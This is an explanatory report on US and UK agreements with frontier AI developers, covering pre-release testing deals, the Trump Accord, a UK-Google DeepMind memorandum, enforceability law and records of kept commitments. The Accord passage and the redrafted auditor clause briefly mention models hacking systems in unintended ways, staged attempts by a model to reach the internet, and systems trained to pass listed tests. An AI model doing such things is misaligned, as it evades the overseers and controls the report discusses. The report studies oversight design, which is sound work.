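# Binding and auditable terms in government partnerships with AI developers

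## What governments and AI companies agree on, and the forms those agreements take

Since 2023 governments have signed a growing number of agreements with the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Under some of them, government scientists test a model before its public release. Others deal with land and electricity for data centres, AI chip factories, or the use of models by ministries and armed forces. Officials and companies tend to call all of these partnerships, whether they are one-page statements of intent or contracts worth up to $200 million. The term doesn't specify whether anyone can act on a broken promise or whether outsiders would find out about it. The best-documented examples come from the United States and the United Kingdom.

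In July 2023 seven US companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, which covered outside testing of models before release. The UK founded an institute for such testing that November. Its American counterpart signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Trump administration renegotiated those arrangements and announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. On 29 September 2026 six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pledge on safety controls and audits.

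Three government bodies appear often in these dealings. The American testing centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include making "voluntary agreements" with developers and leading unclassified tests of capabilities that may endanger national security. The British equivalent is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the technology secretary's department.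 It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, as ARY News reported in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. The third body is the White House Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy across the executive branch. In *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, Frazier (2026) describes an office of 85 staff with little authority that the president did not already have.

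### What each side offers and wants

In a testing deal, the company gives the government access to a model that nobody outside the company has used. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, so that testers can see what the model can do when it isn't blocked. The government provides specialists in weapons and cyberattacks, and rooms where they can work with classified material. It wants to know what the models can do and how American systems compare with foreign ones.

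Companies gain technical help and credibility from working with government testers. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes researchers who look for weaknesses in the safeguards of leading models and help developers repair them. Microsoft said that such tests help it "stay ahead of risks", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and held it back from the public, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing. Security experts cited its findings widely, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). People are more likely to believe a developer's account of a dangerous model when it comes with a government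 laboratory's findings than when it appears only in a press release. The same article quotes Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, explaining the government's interest by saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The arrangement has a weakness, because a tester that has access only by consent has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it is testing.

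Compute deals concern the data centres in which companies train and run models. These centres need land, planning permission and very large amounts of electricity, all of which governments control or influence. In return, governments want investment, jobs and domestic computing capacity. OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with the UK raises the possibility that the company will take part in AI Growth Zones, areas where the government offers data-centre builders easier access to power and help with planning. Public consent has also become part of these deals. According to BingX's *US Tech Giants Sign White House "Ratepayer Protection" Pledge*, seven companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, made a non-binding pledge to the White House that consumers would not bear the cost of powering their data centres, and Trump said at the time that data centres "need some PR help".

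Manufacturing deals are mostly with chipmakers such as Intel and TSMC, whose output AI developers depend on. An advanced chip factory costs billions of dollars, and companies will not always choose to build one where a government would like it. To attract them, governments offer grants and tax credits, or promise to buy what the factory makes. In the United States, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for manufacturing incentives. Recipients have to accept conditions, including a ten-year limit on expanding their chip production in China.

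Governments also buy from AI companies as ordinary customers, and the two sides exchange information as well as money and software. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes of military AI tools. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found that under all four contracts the companies may receive test datasets and briefings on military missions, and they give the department their projections of how AI will advance.

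### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

A government can make an agreement with an AI company in one of seven forms. The table lists them in order of legal strength, but the order is rough because the wording of a particular document can make it stronger or weaker.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | What a breach can lead to | Is the text normally public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | No one | Bad publicity | Yes |
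| Memorandum of understanding (MoU) | Usually no one | Either side leaves | Sometimes |
| Cooperative research agreement | The agency and the company | Termination, in principle damages | Rarely |
| Purchase contract | The buyer and the seller | Withheld payment, damages, termination | In part, often only after a records request |
| Grant with conditions | The agency that pays | Withheld or reclaimed money | The amount usually, the full terms seldom |
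| Mitigation agreement | The government | Penalties, court orders, a forced sale | No |
| Statute | Regulators, prosecutors, sometimes private citizens | Fines, orders, loss of permission to sell | Always |

Pledges work through publicity, so their texts are easy to find. Trump called one such pledge, the 2026 Accord, "morally binding", and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that it is not legally enforceable. A memorandum of understanding adds a named partner and a list of things the two parties intend to do together. Governments also sign memorandums with each other. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* between the US and UK covers chips, data centres and the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI.

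Cooperative research agreements come from American law on federal laboratories. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and know-how, but it may not pay the company, and the agreement settles in advance who will own any inventions. NIST asked the members of the research consortium it set up around the US AI Safety Institute to sign one. The duties are binding, but either side can usually leave at short notice. The law also lets the agency keep commercially sensitive results from the public for up to five years, which is one reason outsiders see little of the work done under these agreements.

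Purchase contracts are enforced through payment. The buyer can refuse to pay for work that does not meet the terms, and a seller who has done the work can sue for the price. In ordinary US federal contracts, the government can also end the deal for its own convenience. Grants also rely on payment, but the agency is funding something it wants built and will not own. The agency has the most leverage over the company before it pays the last instalment, and after that it has to claim money back. Under either arrangement, members of the public have no standing to complain that a term on, say, safety testing went unmet. Only the parties can do that, and both may prefer to let the matter drop.

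Mitigation agreements come from the review of foreign investment. When a foreign buyer wants to acquire an American company, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, can allow the purchase on condition that the parties sign security terms. If they break those terms, the committee can impose a penalty, seek a court order or reopen its review. T-Mobile signed such an agreement in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint. The committee later found that the company had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and had reported some incidents late, and the case ended in 2024 with a $60 million penalty. In another case that year, the foreign owner agreed to pay and to sell its stake. The committee has discretion over enforcement, and for some first-time and inadvertent breaches it sends a letter that records the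 violation but carries no penalty.

Unlike everything above it in the table, a statute applies whether or not the company agrees. Neither country has a general law requiring developers to submit new models to government testers. Britain still relied on voluntary testing in August 2026, with a statutory version under discussion, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

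Testing deals sit so near the top of the table partly by choice. Officials can write a voluntary agreement quickly and change it when the technology changes, and NIST describes flexibility as a feature of CAISI's 2026 agreements. Companies may also share more when a frank disclosure does not put them in breach of anything. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a political version of this argument in May 2026. According to an account relayed by Frazier, he told the president that the laboratories were already working with the government before release and that a formal order might slow them down. The argument is good as long as the companies' interests match the government's, but it does not address what happens when a test goes badly and the company has a launch date to meet, which is the situation the testing exists for.

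### Two tests that come apart

A term is binding if it creates a legal duty, so that breaking it gives someone a remedy, such as money, repayment, a court order or an end to the deal. A term is auditable if it is precise enough, and backed by enough evidence, for an outsider to check whether the parties kept it. It is publicly auditable if anyone can see the text and the evidence.

A company might promise to give government testers every new model thirty days before release. If it makes the promise in a blog post and the testers publish when they received each model, anyone can check whether the company kept its word, but the promise isn't enforceable. If the promise is in a classified contract instead, the government can act on a late delivery, but the public won't find out about it.

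Outsiders need to see an agreement's terms as well as the evidence to tell whether a company has broken it, as a CFIUS enforcement case shows. In 2023 a company paid $990,000 because it had twice failed to keep a statement about its foreign ownership on its website. Any visitor could have seen that the statement was missing, but only someone who had read the company's letter of assurance to CFIUS would have known that this was a breach, and those letters are confidential. CFIUS lists nine penalties and names the company only in T-Mobile's case.

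*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, which has three conditions: others can observe what the agent does, the agent must justify itself before a competent body, and that body can impose consequences. Auditable terms help meet the first condition and binding terms the third, but neither guarantees a forum where the company must explain itself. Rost finds all three conditions in the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of reported harms, hears advisory committees, and can order recalls or withdraw a device from sale. Those powers come from statute, and none of the weaker instruments meets all three conditions. These assessments are one analyst's judgment, but the distinction between the conditions does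 not depend on them.

Whether an agreement's text is public is the easiest part of auditability to observe from outside, so it is a simple way to sort agreements. Binding agreements with fully public texts are hard to find among the large AI deals. The nearest is OpenAI's contract with the Department of Defense. The Intercept obtained it, with more than 400 pages of related paperwork, only by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The government blacked out much of the material, including all of a section headed "System Oversight" in the amendment of 27 February 2026. Google's contract for the military's classified networks is binding and secret, and in September 2026 the government had still not produced it in the same lawsuit.

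The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) was declared "voluntary, not legally binding" by its signatories. Although the text is public, it is hard to audit because much of it concerns what the collaboration "may include", and a reader would have trouble finding a commitment to check OpenAI's conduct against.

The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, dated 31 July 2026, is both non-binding and secret. It is a government procedure and not quite an agreement, but companies' promises to take part are based on it. Officials went through it with companies on 4 August, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was not making it public. When the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the text, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that all seven pages were exempt from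 release, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

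## How wording and legal form decide whether a promise can be enforced

The review framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell how firm its wording is. The White House Accord of September 2026 and the UK's December 2025 memorandum with Google DeepMind are public. Neither creates a legal duty, because of a few of the verbs they use and what their drafters left out.

### What a court needs

Suppose the company in the earlier example signs a letter promising government testers every new model thirty days before release, then delivers one only ten days ahead.

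A judge would ask whether the two sides meant to create legal obligations. English courts presume that businesses do, but the parties can override that presumption in writing. In *Rose and Frank v Crompton*, a case from the 1920s, an American firm and two English paper manufacturers had written that their distribution arrangement was not a legal agreement and bound them only in honour. The House of Lords gave effect to that wording and found no contract in the arrangement itself, but it treated the individual orders that the manufacturers had accepted under it as binding. American courts reach much the same result. A promise can bind someone who never thought about the law, but a clear statement that it has no legal effect usually prevents a contract.

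There must also be an exchange, which lawyers call consideration. Courts don't usually enforce a promise made for nothing in return, so the company must have received something for its thirty days. A return promise is enough, such as the testers' agreement to share their findings. American courts will sometimes enforce a promise without any exchange if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Testers who had hired staff to test a promised model could try that argument.

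The duty has to be definite enough for a judge to tell whether the company broke it and what to award. The British government benefited from this rule in *May and Butcher v The King*. After the First World War it had agreed to sell surplus tents to a firm at prices the two would settle from time to time. When they couldn't agree on a price, the House of Lords held that they had never made a contract, because they had left an essential term unsettled. Even with the words "every new model", a company could argue that an update to an existing model isn't new, or that offering a model to a few chosen customers isn't a release. The thirty days are the firmest part of the promise. If the letter set no time, a court would probably require the company to act within a reasonable time, and the two sides could dispute what is reasonable in an industry with no settled practice.

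Even when a breach is clear, the government needs a remedy. The usual one is money equal to the loss, but testers would struggle to put a price on twenty missing days of testing. Drafters can address this by fixing a sum in advance, or by letting the government ask a court to order the developer to deliver what it promised. Neither is certain to work, because courts can refuse to award a fixed sum that is out of proportion to the interest it protects, and they have discretion over whether to order delivery.

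The person who sues must also have a legal right to do so. *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011) concerned agreements between drug manufacturers and the US health department that capped the prices the manufacturers could charge certain clinics for the poor. A Californian county that ran such clinics sued the manufacturers for overcharging. The Supreme Court rejected the suit because Congress had left enforcement to the department and given the clinics no right to sue. A member of the public worried about an untested model would have a weaker case than the county, which could at least claim a financial loss.

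### When one of the parties is a government

The US government, unlike private companies, which often are, is not bound by an employee who merely appeared to have authority. In most federal purchasing, only a contracting officer acting within a written delegation can commit the government, and the other party bears the risk of dealing with the wrong person. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), a government agent had told Idaho farmers that their reseeded wheat qualified for federal crop insurance, although the regulations excluded it. After the crop failed, the Supreme Court held that the government owed the farmers nothing. An AI company that relies on a senior official's informal assurance is in the same position as the farmers.

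The Antideficiency Act also limits promises to pay. It forbids federal officials to commit the government to spending money that Congress has not yet provided, so many agreements contain a phrase such as "subject to the availability of funds". Open-ended promises are the most vulnerable. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse the manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military used in Vietnam, for their settlement with sick veterans. It did so partly because the Act made it unlikely that any contracting officer had agreed to an unlimited indemnity. An agency's promise to cover all of a developer's losses if government testers leaked its model would meet the same obstacle, unless a statute allowed it.

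A company that sues the US government over a contract can generally recover money but can't get an order making the agency perform, while the government can seek such an order against the company. British law has a similar rule for ordinary civil claims against the Crown. British judges have also doubted whether an assurance can bind a government. During the First World War, British officials told the Swedish owners of the ship *Amphitrite* that it could leave port if it carried enough approved cargo, then refused to let it go. The court held in 1921 that the assurance was only an expression of intention. Lawyers have criticised the ruling as too broad, and ordinary commercial contracts do bind the Crown, but a company that relies on a ministerial letter may still be unable to enforce it.

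### The Accord, clause by clause

Trump signed the Accord, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with six executives. Hindustan Times lists them as Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google. However, The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) lists SpaceX instead of xAI. A contract would have had to identify the legal entity that Musk was committing.

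The signatories begin by stating their belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They then write that they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. This wording only states an opinion about what companies ought to do, so a company that sincerely holds that opinion but does nothing hasn't violated the statement.

The first layer is internal controls that monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment, where alignment means roughly whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Outsiders can sometimes observe such hacking. An intrusion would show that the controls had failed, but the company could reply that it had controls, as the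 Accord advises. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky's complaint that the signatories defined neither "alignment" nor "robust internal controls" and proposed no way to measure them.

Under the second layer, a company should "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that problems get fixed. The text sets no size for the team and gives it no power to stop a release, so a company with any safety staff could claim to comply already. The third layer is an outside auditor or evaluator. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which should receive both groups' reports and ensure that the company acts on them. The committee is the easiest part to audit, because it either exists or doesn't, and companies often publish who sits on their board committees. But as National Law Review's *Trump’s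 AI Accord* points out, the text does not specify what the directors must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

Two phrases come closer to a promise. The companies write that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a closing sentence in which they say they are "committed to doing this", meaning the controls and audits. "Committed" is stronger than "should", but the same sentence begins "Regardless of whether this is required of companies", and the one before it suggests that turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time. The companies therefore probably did not think they were creating legal duties. The text also gives no deadline.

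The companies therefore use their firmest verb for meetings with each other. Those meetings could create a legal problem of their own, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. Amodei had asked the government in September to waive those restrictions so that companies could cooperate on safety. Trump's signature doesn't change the law, though it might suggest that federal officials will not object. State attorneys general and private firms can also sue under the same laws.

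*'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" when a reporter asked whether it was binding in any way. The phrase is close to the honour clause in *Rose and Frank*, and it would help a company show that nobody had intended a contract. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that he also said the companies would be "policing each other". To do that, they would need a right to inspect one another's controls or to complain about a rival's, and the four layers contain no such right.

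Accounts of the Accord have tended to make its terms sound stronger than they are. Republic World writes that companies "must" adopt controls that the document "mandates". Sanger writes that the companies committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle, although the auditor clause mentions neither embedding nor whistleblowing. Some companies had made separate public promises about embedded evaluators earlier that month, which may explain the difference. Such loose wording can lead newspaper readers to believe in duties that no signatory accepted.

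### The UK's memorandum with Google DeepMind

The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the department's joint work with the company on public services, science and AI security. It states that it is "voluntary, not legally binding". English courts would normally respect that statement, whatever verbs the memorandum uses elsewhere.

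Most of the promises are weakly worded. The two sides "will explore" a version of Google's Gemini models for government departments, and the company "may offer" engineering expertise. It "will seek to develop" a Gemini grounded in the national curriculum for England, a promise it would keep even if it tried and failed. A few promises are firmer. British scientists "will receive priority access" to Google DeepMind's newest scientific tools, and the text names four, including AlphaEvolve and WeatherNext. A British researcher could find out whether she can use AlphaEvolve, but it would be harder to establish whether she got access before researchers in other countries, which is presumably what "priority" means.

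The sentence most relevant to safety has the same weakness. Google DeepMind is to provide UK AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models". The parties do not list the models, set a number of days or require access before release. If UK AISI's testers received a model a week after the public did, the company could still say they had better technical access than ordinary users. The wording leaves room for a more exact arrangement in a separate document, and the memorandum is "without prejudice" to existing or future binding agreements.

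The memorandum's most precise terms are its disclaimers. It creates no financial commitments and obliges neither side to pursue any commercial agreement. Taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company when it competes for government work. This protects DSIT against the charge that it is trading contracts for access, but also removes the most obvious benefit Google could have received in exchange. The only two uses of "shall" concern data. The parties undertake to handle shared data lawfully, which they would have to do anyway, and not to process personal data between them until they have a suitable data-sharing agreement.

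The memorandum lasts 36 months from the last signature, so it should run until about December 2028. In a binding contract, a fixed term would hold both sides to their duties until it ended. Here it mainly gives officials a renewal date, because either side can stop cooperating earlier without penalty and neither has to report on progress. The memorandum identifies the parties properly, naming the company as Google LLC, with its address in California. Demis Hassabis signed as chief executive of Google DeepMind, so if the document had been a contract, DSIT's lawyers would have wanted evidence that he could sign for Google LLC.

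The 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, which the UK government published five months earlier, is even looser. It has no duration and does not name any product that OpenAI will supply. It uses "may" to introduce possible activities five times, compared with once in the Google DeepMind text. Even a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI is only a possibility.

### The test from foreign-investment reviews

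American officials already have a method for judging a company's security promises. Before CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment, accepts a mitigation agreement, it must decide that the terms resolve the national-security concern. By law, it must consider whether the terms are likely to be effective, whether someone can verify compliance, and whether the government can monitor and enforce them.

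An agreement is effective if keeping its promises would remove the danger. A law firm's briefing, *Department of Justice Announces Increased Monitoring and Enforcement of National Security Agreements*, describes officials who consider how the obligations would work in the "real world" and take the parties' motives and incentives into account. Verification requires evidence, such as access logs or an inspector's report, and monitoring requires someone whose job is to review that evidence regularly. Enforcement requires consequences for a breach. Besides penalties and court orders, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) allows CFIUS to negotiate a plan to repair the breach, and the committee can find a company that ignores the plan in material breach. It can also require the company, for five years, to submit any new foreign-investment deals for review.

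Two days after the Accord was signed, Connor Martin, a former deputy director of CFIUS, applied this test to it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He wrote that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because no evidence could prove them false. He saw promising ideas in the four layers but nothing that legally compelled a signatory to change its behaviour.

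On effectiveness, Martin focuses on the companies' budgets rather than the wording. Money, staff and computing power used to make a model safer cannot be used to make it more capable. A company will shift them to safety only if extra spending there is as profitable as extra spending on capability, or if safety failures become expensive enough to justify the shift. He cites Reuters' report that Anthropic lost $8 billion on operations in 2025, and argues that companies under that kind of pressure will keep racing whatever their leaders believe. Customers and investors could punish a company for breaking a public pledge, especially if it is about to sell shares, but only if they know about the breach, and the Accord does little to inform them.

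Verification under the Accord fails because companies set their own standards and need not publish an audit report. The public may therefore have to rely on what the companies choose to say about the results, as National Law Review notes. No federal agency is responsible for monitoring the companies, and the Accord states no consequence for a company that ignores it.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the Accord, because CFIUS negotiates from a stronger position. Companies under review want to complete a deal, and the president can block it if they refuse CFIUS's terms. The White House had no similar permission to withhold from the six signatories, and better drafting alone would not have given it that leverage. Sanger observes that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release the models it will help create.

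### Rewriting the auditor clause

The Accord's auditor clause advises each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended. An enforceable version might read like this:

> (1) Within 60 days of signing, the Company shall hire an external auditor that the Agency has approved in writing and that has earned nothing from the Company in the previous two years except audit fees. (2) Every six months, and before it releases any model above the threshold in Annex A, the Company shall have the auditor test whether the controls listed in Annex B meet the measures given there. (3) Within five working days of a request, the Company shall provide the models, records and staff interviews that the auditor asks for. (4) The Company shall require the auditor to send its full report to the Agency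 and to the Company's board on the same day, and shall publish the report within 30 days, omitting only the kinds of information listed in Annex C. (5) The Company shall not release a model that has failed a test until the auditor confirms that the Company has repaired the fault. (6) For each day of breach, the Company shall pay the sum in Annex D, and the Agency may ask a federal court to order compliance. (7) In return, the Agency shall test the Company's models against classified threats, subject to the availability of appropriated funds.

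Replacing "should" with "shall" and naming the company turns the advice into that company's duty. The change is easy to draft, but a general counsel will now scrutinise the rest of the wording more closely. The 60-day limit gives the agency a date on which it can declare a breach. It also favours auditors who are ready now, and few organisations can test the most advanced models.

National Law Review notes that the Accord sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors and lets the company choose and pay its own. Agency approval and the two-year rule address this gap, but the company still pays under the new version, so some pressure on the auditor remains. The agency also needs staff who can judge auditors, and the two-year rule may exclude the consultants who know the company's systems best.

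The duty is definite mainly because of the annexes. Annex A specifies which models are covered, and Annex B replaces "operating as intended" with measures that a company can pass or fail. For instance, Annex B could require the monitoring system to catch a stated share of staged attempts by a model to reach the internet. Writing such measures takes months of technical work, and a company may then train its systems to pass the listed tests while neglecting other dangers. The auditor would therefore need some freedom to add unannounced tests, which would make the duty slightly less definite.

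Requiring access within five days prevents the company from complying on paper while withholding evidence from the auditor. But each additional person with access to the model's internal files could also leak them. Same-day reporting stops management from editing bad news before the agency sees it. Publishing a version of the report lets the public audit the term, but it also gives the company a reason to want a cautious report, since its rivals will read it. The parties will therefore bargain hard over Annex C.

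The ban on releasing a failed model is the most valuable change for safety and the most expensive for the company, which could lose weeks of sales while a rival outside the agreement goes ahead. The daily payment costs it much less. At $1 million a day, a 30-day breach would cost $30 million, under one per cent of the $4.6 billion in revenue that Reuters reported for Anthropic in 2025. A much larger sum might change the company's behaviour, but a court could then refuse to enforce it because it is a penalty. This is a reason to include the court order and to prefer a statute, because Congress can set fines without showing that they match a loss.

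The last paragraph supplies the exchange and stays within the limit on spending. The clause would still need an agency with legal authority to accept it and an official with the power to sign. CAISI has no general power to fine developers. Several bills in Congress would give a regulator such powers whether or not the companies agree.

### The case for loose wording

A company would probably reject parts of that clause, and officials who prefer softer terms would cite this as a reason for them. They have three main arguments, and the most familiar is speed. According to Sanger, the reasoning since 2023 has been that federal rules can't keep up with new models, so companies should start monitoring themselves at once. The Accord did come quickly, after one lunch at the White House, but the signatories postponed the slower work of deciding what an auditor tests and what counts as failure to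 their future meetings. CFIUS shows that binding terms need not take years. It has 45 days to review a deal and normally another 45 to investigate, although parties often withdraw and refile to gain time for negotiation.

Speed is a better reason to accept a pledge the first time than the second. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew pledges alone would not be enough and so followed them with an executive order. Trump cancelled the order, and three years after the original pledge the companies have made another with less detail. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that the Accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

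The record gives little support to a second argument for soft terms, that they attract more companies, including those that would never sign a contract. According to Hindustan Times, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and two Palantir executives attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. All three companies had joined the more detailed Biden commitments, which had fifteen signatories by September 2023. The White House may not have asked everyone in the room, and a company that mainly sells software built on other firms' models may have seen little reason to join. Microsoft's absence is harder to explain, since it trains its own models and had agreed to CAISI testing in May.

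Even people who backed the Accord read it differently. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" and treated the matter as settled. The Accord's vague wording allowed both readings, and may have been necessary to get Amodei and Musk to agree. There is some value in a public statement that outside audits are normal, but the wording would provide little basis for settling a later dispute over what the companies owe.

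The argument from changing technology is the strongest. National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may age better than a rule about exactly how to build a model. This supports moving technical detail from the main text into annexes, as the rewritten clause does. It doesn't justify leaving out the date by which a company hires an auditor or the name of the agency that receives the report, since neither depends on how models work. The annexes would still need regular revision, and either side could stall. The old measures should stay in force until the parties agree on new ones, because a clause that left the measures to future agreement would face the same problem that made the tent sale in *May and Butcher* unenforceable.

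## What companies and governments have done under voluntary commitments

Researchers, journalists and members of parliament have tried to find out how often AI companies keep promises that no court would enforce. They have had to rely mostly on what the companies publish about themselves.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The longest record is of companies' promises to the Biden White House. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on their eight commitments. These included testing models for dangers, labelling AI-generated content, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves who could copy and run them.

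The commitments were too broad to mark as kept or broken, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording, such as whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question and agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if it had published the evidence itself, so leaks and press reports did not count.

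The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 25 points out of 30, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the team stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that followed in September 2023 averaged 45. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to what they promised. If so, the scores are weak evidence of whether the pledge changed anything, since a company that had tested its models for years got the same point as one that started because of the White House.

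Companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, averaging 92 per cent, but many earned those points only because they make no audio or image models. The eight that do make them averaged 84 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, at 17 per cent. The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, which can't be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. Only Anthropic indicated having an insider-risk programme.

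Some of these zeros may reflect secrecy rather than neglect. A company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights, and except on public reporting, the signatories never promised to publish proof. Wang and colleagues reply that every question on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more than they do. Secrecy is a poorer excuse for the low score on rewards for reporting flaws, because a reward that nobody has heard of won't attract many reports. The average there was 34 per cent, and eight companies scored zero.

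The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because companies only "commit generally" to such aims in the text. A stricter reader could have refused Meta the point. The commitments could also be read as requiring very little of some companies, because the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any already released, and a company whose products trailed the leaders might never have made one. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

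The scores describe the companies two years and several generations of models ago. Wang and colleagues' criticism of the commitments' design is less dated. The White House created no way to monitor the commitments and did not ask companies to report on them. The researchers recommended that signatories report publicly after six months on what they had done, which the Accord of September 2026 does not require.

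### The Seoul commitments

A summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in Seoul in May 2024 produced a more exact promise. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai among them, as well as the large American developers. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), each company would set thresholds for severe risks and would not develop or deploy a model that exceeded them. Each would also publish its framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025, so an outsider could at least check whether a company had published a document by then.

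At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given UK AISI that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The institute later got access, and ministers now say it tests the most capable models before deployment.

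Most of the leading developers published a framework, though some signatories did not. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed eleven published frameworks in early 2025, including a draft from xAI. Inflection and 01.AI were among the signatories that had not published one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve, by which time four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund still counted twelve in early 2026, a year after the deadline for publishing.

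The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, however, announced in February 2025 that most of the sixteen companies had fallen short of at least part of the promise, and named Mistral, Meta and xAI. Meta and xAI are also on METR's list, which covers the documents that companies had published, whereas the Midas Project compared companies' conduct with each part of the promise. A company can therefore meet the deadline with a framework that leaves out what it was meant to contain.

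The British government has avoided making such judgments in public. *Google* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records, reproduces two parliamentary questions the government received about Google in the summer of 2025. The second asked how ministers assessed Google's compliance in relation to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The minister, Feryal Clark, repeated her earlier reply that she expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was discussing the frameworks with the developers. She did not say whether Google had complied. This may be partly because the institute depends on Google's consent.

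Since then, part of the Seoul promise has become law. California, New York and the European Union have moved to require the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Companies also promised in Seoul not to go ahead with a model that is too dangerous, but the first company to put such a promise in writing has since withdrawn its own.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

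Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, and other companies modelled their frameworks on it. The policy required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place if tests showed that a model had reached a certain capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If Anthropic could not introduce the safeguards in time, it would pause development and release.

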